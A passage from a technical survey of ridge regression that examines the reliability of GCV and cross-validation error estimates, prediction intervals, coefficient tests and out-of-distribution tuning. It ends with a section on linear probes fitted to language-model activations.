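With correlated noise, GCV is a third of the true error and below the noise variance, while Altman's estimate is about 50% too high. The naive estimates are also too low or too high in the plots of Atanasov and colleagues, where correlations persist over about 100 samples. Minimizing GCV here also gives too small a penalty, about L = 0.14, while the true error is smallest near L = 0.45. Using the smaller penalty raises the prediction error from 1.75 to 1.82.

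The second row shows why CorrGCV needs the noise to share the correlations. The ratio of prediction error to training error is 5.5 for the part due to the signal but 1.8 for the part due to independent noise, so the right multiplier depends on how much of the response is noise. We can't determine this from the training error at a single penalty. With shared correlations, both ratios are 5.5. Independent noise is quite plausible in practice, for instance when the features drift slowly and each response has its own measurement error.

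CorrGCV also requires J. One series isn't enough to estimate all its entries, but if the correlation depends only on the time between two samples, there are only n numbers to estimate, or fewer with a parametric form such as exponential decay.

The estimate applies to a test point far from the training data. A forecast for the near future has a lower error because the new sample and its noise resemble the latest training samples and their noise. Atanasov and colleagues prove that the error is always lower and find that multiplying the estimate by 1 − k'J^-1 k works well, where k now denotes the vector of correlations between the new sample and the training samples. For exponential decay over 100 samples and a forecast five steps ahead, the multiplier is 1 − e^(-0.1), or about 0.095. The multiplier is smaller for nearer steps and averages about 0.058 over the first five. A user who holds out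 the five samples after the training window would therefore measure only about 6% of the long-run error.

### Estimating the signal and noise separately

*ROTI-GCV* (Luo, Li and Sur, 2024) handles dependent samples when the noise is independent. It requires X to be right-rotationally invariant, meaning that its distribution stays the same under any rotation of the feature space. This rules out most feature correlations but allows samples that depend on each other or vary widely in length.

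The method uses the training error at many penalties. At each penalty, the limiting training error is a known combination of r2 and s2, with weights that depend only on the eigenvalues of XX'. For example, with independent samples and n = p, it is 0.171 r2 + 0.447 s2 at L = 1 and 0.709 r2 + 0.845 s2 at L = 10. Luo and colleagues estimate r2 and s2 from these equations by least squares and put the estimates into the formula for the prediction error. They prove that the resulting estimate is consistent for all penalties between two positive constants.

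Their experiments have n = p = 1,000 and s2 = r2 = 1. When consecutive samples have correlation 0.8, they describe the GCV and leave-one-out curves as "wildly off". Their formula for the limit of GCV gives the 1.35 in the table above, so GCV estimates the excess error as 0.35 when it is actually 0.74. The predictors tuned by GCV and leave-one-out were still nearly as good as those tuned by their own method, which surprised them.

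For GCV there is a simple explanation. Averaged over the coefficients and the noise, GCV is proportional to

(average of (d + L0)/(d + L)^2) / (average of 1/(d + L))^2

where the averages run over the n eigenvalues d of XX'/n and L0 = g s2/r2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is smallest at L = L0 whatever the eigenvalues are. L0 is also the penalty that minimises the true error for uncorrelated features, for any X. So when the noise is independent and the signal has no preferred direction, GCV finds the right penalty even if its estimate of the error is badly wrong. The same holds for samples of different lengths.

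Real signals often line up with the strongest eigenvectors, and Luo and colleagues have a second version of the method for that case. It estimates the aligned part of the signal by regression on those eigenvectors and treats the remainder as before. They tested it on 30-minute returns of 493 stocks, recorded every minute, so consecutive rows shared 29 minutes of data. They simulated the responses, which let them compute the true error, and the new estimates were closer to it than those from GCV or leave-one-out. The method still depends on a correctly specified linear model, and Luo and colleagues say it has difficulty when the feature covariance has a much more complicated structure than a few dominant directions.

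## What a user can rely on in a fitted ridge predictor

GCV and leave-one-out closely estimate the average squared error on new samples, but the error on any one new sample remains unknown. When n = p and s2 = r2 = L = 1, the prediction error is 1.618. A typical prediction misses by the square root of that, 1.27, while always predicting zero misses by 1.41. With a million samples and a million features, GCV estimates the prediction error to within a fraction of a per cent, but the typical miss is still 1.27.

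In logistic regression too, the average error can be known precisely while individual outcomes remain uncertain. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) estimates the average log loss of a ridge-penalised model that predicts yes-or-no outcomes, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On two medical data sets, SUPPORT and Pima, the estimates were 0.487 and 0.533, with 95% intervals of 0.477 to 0.497 and 0.498 to 0.568. These intervals need only one fit and took about a two-hundredth of the time of a method that refits the model 200 times. The SUPPORT interval extends about 2% either side of the estimate, but a log loss of 0.487 means that the model gave the true outcome a (geometric) average probability of 61%, which leaves a great deal of doubt about any one patient.

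### Intervals for a new outcome

A prediction interval is a range around the prediction that should contain the new outcome with a stated probability. If the features and noise are Gaussian, the error on a new sample is Gaussian too, with a variance equal to the prediction error. In the example with n = p, a user might build a nominal 95% interval in three ways:

| variance used for the interval | half-width | new outcomes covered |
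|---|---|---|
| noise variance, 1 | 1.96 | 88% |
| training error, 0.618 | 1.54 | 77% |
| prediction error, 1.618 | 2.49 | 95% |

An interval based on the noise alone is too narrow, even if the user knows s2 exactly, because it leaves out the error in the coefficients. An interval based on the training residuals is narrower still. Its width is L/L* = 1 − D/n times the correct width, so its coverage depends only on D/n, the effective degrees of freedom per sample. The coverage is 92% at D/n = 0.1, 86% at 0.25 and 67% at 0.5.

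Gibbs and Candès (2025), in *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions*, prove that under mild moment conditions this shortfall stays constant in the proportional regime, whatever the noise distribution. In their simulations with a 90% coverage target and a penalty of 0.1, the intervals from training residuals covered too few outcomes even with 200 samples and 10 or 20 features, which many users would regard as a low-dimensional problem.

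A simple remedy is to replace the training residuals with leave-one-out errors. Steinberger and Leeb (2018), in *Conditional predictive inference for high-dimensional stable algorithms*, form an interval by adding the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these errors to the new prediction. They prove that the interval has nearly the right coverage for the training set at hand if removing one sample hardly changes the prediction at a new point and the predictor's error stays bounded. The error need not go to zero, and the noise need not be Gaussian. Their examples include least squares with p below n. Ridge with a fixed positive penalty also meets the first condition, because removing one of n samples moves the prediction by an amount of order 1/√n. The single-fit shortcut gives the leave-one-out errors. In the example, it divides each residual by about 0.618, which increases the spread from 0.79 to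 the correct 1.27.

For each candidate value of the new outcome, full conformal inference adds the new sample with that value to the training set, refits, and keeps the value if its residual is not among the largest 5%. Averaged over training sets, the kept values include the new outcome at least 95% of the time for any n and p, provided that the old and new samples are independent and come from the same distribution. This average guarantee doesn't rule out poor coverage for the one training set a user has. Gibbs and Candès prove that, for ridge, the coverage given the training set also tends to 95%. They assume that the coefficients are drawn at random and that the features are uncorrelated, though features in the same sample may share a random scale.

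The user can also choose the penalty from the training data alone, without repeating the choice for each candidate value, as long as the penalty stays away from zero. In simulations with p/n = 0.25, coverage approached the target about as fast with a penalty chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation as with a fixed one.

All these guarantees average over new samples, so they allow the interval to fail for particular kinds of sample. In the example, the fit keeps 38% of the signal on average, so it underestimates strong signals badly. The formulas for uncorrelated Gaussian features give the coverage of the 95% interval for each value of the true signal x'b, whose standard deviation is 1:

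| true signal | average prediction | covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 87% |
| 3 | 1.15 | 72% |

At the best penalty, samples with a prediction of 0.8 have outcomes that average 0.8, and the interval covers 95% of those outcomes. The same holds for any other prediction. The intervals work less well for samples with the most extreme true values, and a user cannot tell which samples these are without seeing the true signal.

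### When Bayesian ridge intervals have the right width

Ridge is also the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior, so Bayesian software attaches an interval to each prediction automatically. For a penalty L the prior variance of each coefficient must be s2/(nL). The variance of the interval is then s2 plus a claimed excess of (s2/n) tr(CQ), averaged over new samples. Whether this matches the true excess error depends on the penalty. With n = p, s2 = r2 = 1 and uncorrelated features:

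| L | claimed excess | true excess | coverage of nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.51 | 4.57 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 2.70 | 1.30 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.852 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.981 | 84% |

The claimed excess contains the correct variance, but its bias is calculated as if b had the length implied by the prior. The implied squared length is p s2/(nL), or g s2/L. At L = 10, it is 0.1, while the true squared length is 1, so the interval allows for only a tenth of the true bias of 0.845. At L = 0.1, it is 10, and the interval allows for ten times the true bias. The implied and true lengths agree when L = g s2/r2, which is also the best penalty for prediction.

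The 87% coverage at L = 10 looks tolerable only because most of the interval's width comes from the noise. An interval for the signal x'b alone, computed from the same posterior, covers the true value for only 48% of new samples.

In September 2026, Popa and colleagues derived this boundary by comparing Bayesian intervals with split conformal ones, which fit the model on part of the data and take the width from the errors on the rest. Both intervals have the same centre. The Bayesian interval is wider and covers too much when r2 L is below s2 g, and it is narrower and covers too little when r2 L is above s2 g. A narrow Bayesian interval can therefore be a sign of low coverage instead of precision. The coverage followed the formula in their simulations of 54 combinations of aspect ratio, penalty and signal strength, with 400 samples for fitting and 400 for calibration.

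Popa and colleagues take s2 as known in their Bayesian calculations and warn against substituting the training error for it. In the example at L = 1, the training error of 0.618 times the posterior factor of 1.618 gives exactly 1. With that substitution, the Bayesian interval is no wider than the one built from the noise alone and covers 88%, although its coverage should be correct at this penalty.

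Even with few features, Gaussian prediction intervals can also have the wrong coverage if the noise isn't Gaussian. With Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, a nominal 80% Gaussian interval covers 84% of outcomes and a nominal 99% interval covers 97%. Popa and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in simulations with five features, whereas split conformal intervals stayed close to their target coverage.

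When features are correlated, the best penalty is guaranteed to give the Bayesian interval the right width only if the signal has no preferred direction. For any covariance, the interval's variance is close to s2 L*/L. In the earlier two-level example with the signal in the strong directions, the best penalty L is 0.13 and L* is 0.246, so the interval implies an excess error of 0.89 s2, while the true excess is 0.129 s2. The interval is much too wide because the prior spreads the signal over 10,000 weak directions that contain none.

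Intervals for single coefficients have a similar problem. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) considers one unknown number with a Gaussian prior of variance 1, observed once with noise of variance 1. An 80% posterior interval covers the true value 80% of the time on average over the prior, but 93% of the time if the true value is 0, 79% if it is 1 and only 43% if it is 2. Changing the width cannot make coverage equal across true values, because the interval is centred on a shrunken estimate. A user therefore cannot rely on the average coverage for a particular coefficient chosen because it looks large.

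### Good predictions with poor coefficients

Let RP be the limiting prediction error at the best penalty, noise included, and RE the limiting squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients. Dobriban and Wager prove that, when the signal has no preferred direction,

1 − s2/RP = g (1 − RE/r2)

for every limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of C. They call this an inaccuracy principle. It holds because each side equals the effective degrees of freedom per sample, D/n. On the left, RP at the best penalty is s2 L*/L, and D/n = 1 − L/L*. On the right, D/n is also g(1 − LM), where M is the average of 1/(d + L) over the eigenvalues of S, and RE is s2 g M.

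At n = p the relation becomes RE × RP = r2 s2, and no penalty can bring the product lower. With uncorrelated features and s2 = r2 = 1, the coefficient error RE is 0.618 and the prediction error RP is 1.618. Correlation between features makes prediction easier and estimation harder. If a tenth of the feature directions have variance 10 and the others have almost none, the signal variance is still 1, but the prediction error falls to 1.10, close to the noise variance. The coefficient error rises to 0.91, where a vector of zeros would have an error of 1. This happens because nine tenths of the squared length of b lies along directions in which the features hardly vary. The data contain no information about that part of b, and it hardly affects predictions for new samples from the same distribution.

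Even with uncorrelated features, individual fitted coefficients are unreliable. In the example with n = p, a typical true coefficient has size 1/√p. Its fitted value has a mean of 38% of the true value and a standard deviation of 0.49/√p, so it has the wrong sign 22% of the time. The fitted coefficient vector makes an angle of about 52 degrees with the true vector b.

A formal test has to correct for the shrinkage. In *Central limit theorems for high-dimensional ridge regression under uniform subsampling*, Lam, Dörnemann and Dette (2026) study ridge fits to a random subset of the samples, used to save computing time. They prove that the estimate of any fixed combination of coefficients is approximately Gaussian around a shrunken version of the true value. With uncorrelated features, the shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + L*), with L* computed for the selected samples. Dividing the estimate by this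 factor corrects the bias. They also give a consistent estimate of the variance, so a user can test whether a coefficient has a particular value.

The test requires r2 to go to zero as n grows. Otherwise, the signal carried by all the other features acts as extra noise in each fitted coefficient. In the example, this raises the variance of the fitted value from 0.171/n to 0.236/n and makes the estimate of the noise variance tend to 1.618 instead of 1. The paper's theorem for correlated features doesn't need this condition, but it centres the fitted value on a combination of all the unknown coefficients, which a user can't compute.

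With n = p and L = 1, the test detects a coefficient of size √(s2/n) about 15% of the time at the 5% level. This drops to about 10% if the model is fitted to a random half of the samples with the same raw penalty. The test reliably detects only effects several times larger than √(s2/n).

### New samples from a different distribution

All the error estimates so far assume that new samples resemble the training samples. Suppose that the features of the new samples have covariance C0 instead of C, while the coefficients and the noise stay the same. The excess error of the fitted predictor is then

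(w − b)'C0(w − b)

The errors w − b are large along directions in which the training features varied little. They add little to the prediction error on the training distribution, but they add more if the new features vary more along those directions. The squared coefficient error from the previous section is the case C0 = I.

In the two-level example, with a signal of r2 = 50.5 spread evenly over all directions and L at its best value, 0.2, the excess error is 0.61. If the standard deviation of the new features doubles along the weak directions, where each variance was 0.01, the excess error rises to 2.06. GCV uses only training data, so it still gives a prediction error of 1.61 when the true one is 3.06.

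*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* proves that when the signal has no preferred direction, the best penalty is g s2/r2 for every C0. A user can therefore still tune the penalty by GCV, even though the GCV estimate of the error is wrong. In this case, a user who knows s2 can also recover the error without new responses, because the excess error at the best penalty is s2 times the average of x'Qx/n over the new samples.

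When the signal does have a direction, the best penalty can change sign. Take uncorrelated training features and p above n, a setting in which the best penalty for the training distribution is positive. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* gives a condition under which a negative penalty is best for the new distribution. In the notation used here, the variance of the new features along b, divided by their average variance, must exceed

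1 + (s2/r2) × (g/(g − 1))^3

At g = 2, this is 9 when s2 = r2 and 1.08 when s2 = r2/100. Shrinkage hurts predictions more when new samples vary mostly along the signal, and a negative penalty undoes some of that harm.

The relation between features and response can also change after training. If the coefficients double in the example with n = p, the excess error rises from 0.618 to 2.85, and the user could not have predicted this from the training data. Smaller penalties reduce the error in this case, and the best penalty can be negative even when p is below n, which never happens without a shift.

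The best penalty also drifts on real images. On MNIST, the same paper kept the training distribution fixed and left more and more digits out of the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits, 0.48 without the 4s, 0 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. A user cannot find such a value from the training data. The paper leaves open how to choose the penalty from data under a shift when the signal has a direction. It notes that one existing method, which creates artificial labels for the new samples, has not been proved consistent in the proportional regime.

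### Linear probes on neural networks

A linear probe is a linear predictor trained on a neural network's internal activations, usually to find out whether a layer contains certain information. The activations are its features, and the number of labelled examples is often comparable to the number of features. Fitting a probe with squared loss and a ridge penalty is therefore ordinary ridge regression on fixed features, which is the setting Moakher and colleagues study.

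The limits described above also apply to linear probes trained on a model's activations. Low error on held-out examples shows that a linear combination of the activations predicts the label on that distribution, but not that the fitted direction is the one the label depends on, particularly since activations tend to be strongly correlated. A probe trained on one kind of text may also fail on another kind that varies along directions that hardly varied in training, and cross-validation on the training text does not measure this.

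Probes often use only the leading principal components of the activations, the directions in which they vary most. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, calculate how many components to keep. In their model, pretraining finds the leading components of unlabelled Gaussian data, and probing fits least squares on those components with a separate labelled sample. The data have the same variance in every direction except one, where it is larger. The number of components plays the role of the penalty.

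The coefficient error, prediction error and training error all have proven exact limits in this model. The leading component is informative only when the number of unlabelled samples exceeds a threshold. If the strong direction has variance 3 and the others have variance 1, the threshold is one unlabelled sample for every four features. Below it, the leading component is asymptotically unrelated to the strong direction. The squared cosine of the angle between the leading component and the strong direction is 0.5 with one sample per feature and 0.93 with ten samples per feature.

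The formulas give three regimes. When labelled and unlabelled data are both scarce, keeping all components is best, because the leading ones are unreliable. When unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are few, keeping a small number of components is best. When labels are plentiful, there is little reason to drop any. If unlabelled data are unlimited, r2 = s2, and half of r2 lies along the strong direction, dropping the weakest components stops helping once there are three labelled samples per feature. If all of r2 lies along the strong direction, dropping components always helps. Njaradi and colleagues derive the boundary between the first two regimes only approximately, by comparing keeping all components with keeping almost none.

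They then tested the pattern on trained networks. Linear autoencoders, which compress their input and reconstruct it, followed the predicted boundaries closely on synthetic Gaussian data. Nonlinear ones departed from them when pretraining data were scarce. The tests on real language used Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, and the training step stood in for the amount of unlabelled data. The main task was to classify the sentiment of sentences from the final hidden layer's activations.

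With 2,000 labelled examples, models trained for longer did best with fewer components. With larger labelled sets, accuracy rose steadily with more components. With about 100 examples, the best number of components was high again, which Njaradi and colleagues attribute to a weak match between the task and the strongest pretraining directions. Corrupting some of the training labels lowered the best number, as the theory predicts for noisier responses. The pattern was similar across nine language tasks and in models with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

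The results on Pythia agree with the theory only qualitatively. The activations have eigenvalues that roughly follow a power law, rather than one strong direction, and the tests measure classification accuracy, while the theorems are about squared error. The formulas therefore don't give the right number of components for a real probe, and a user still has to choose it using labelled examples not used to fit the probe.
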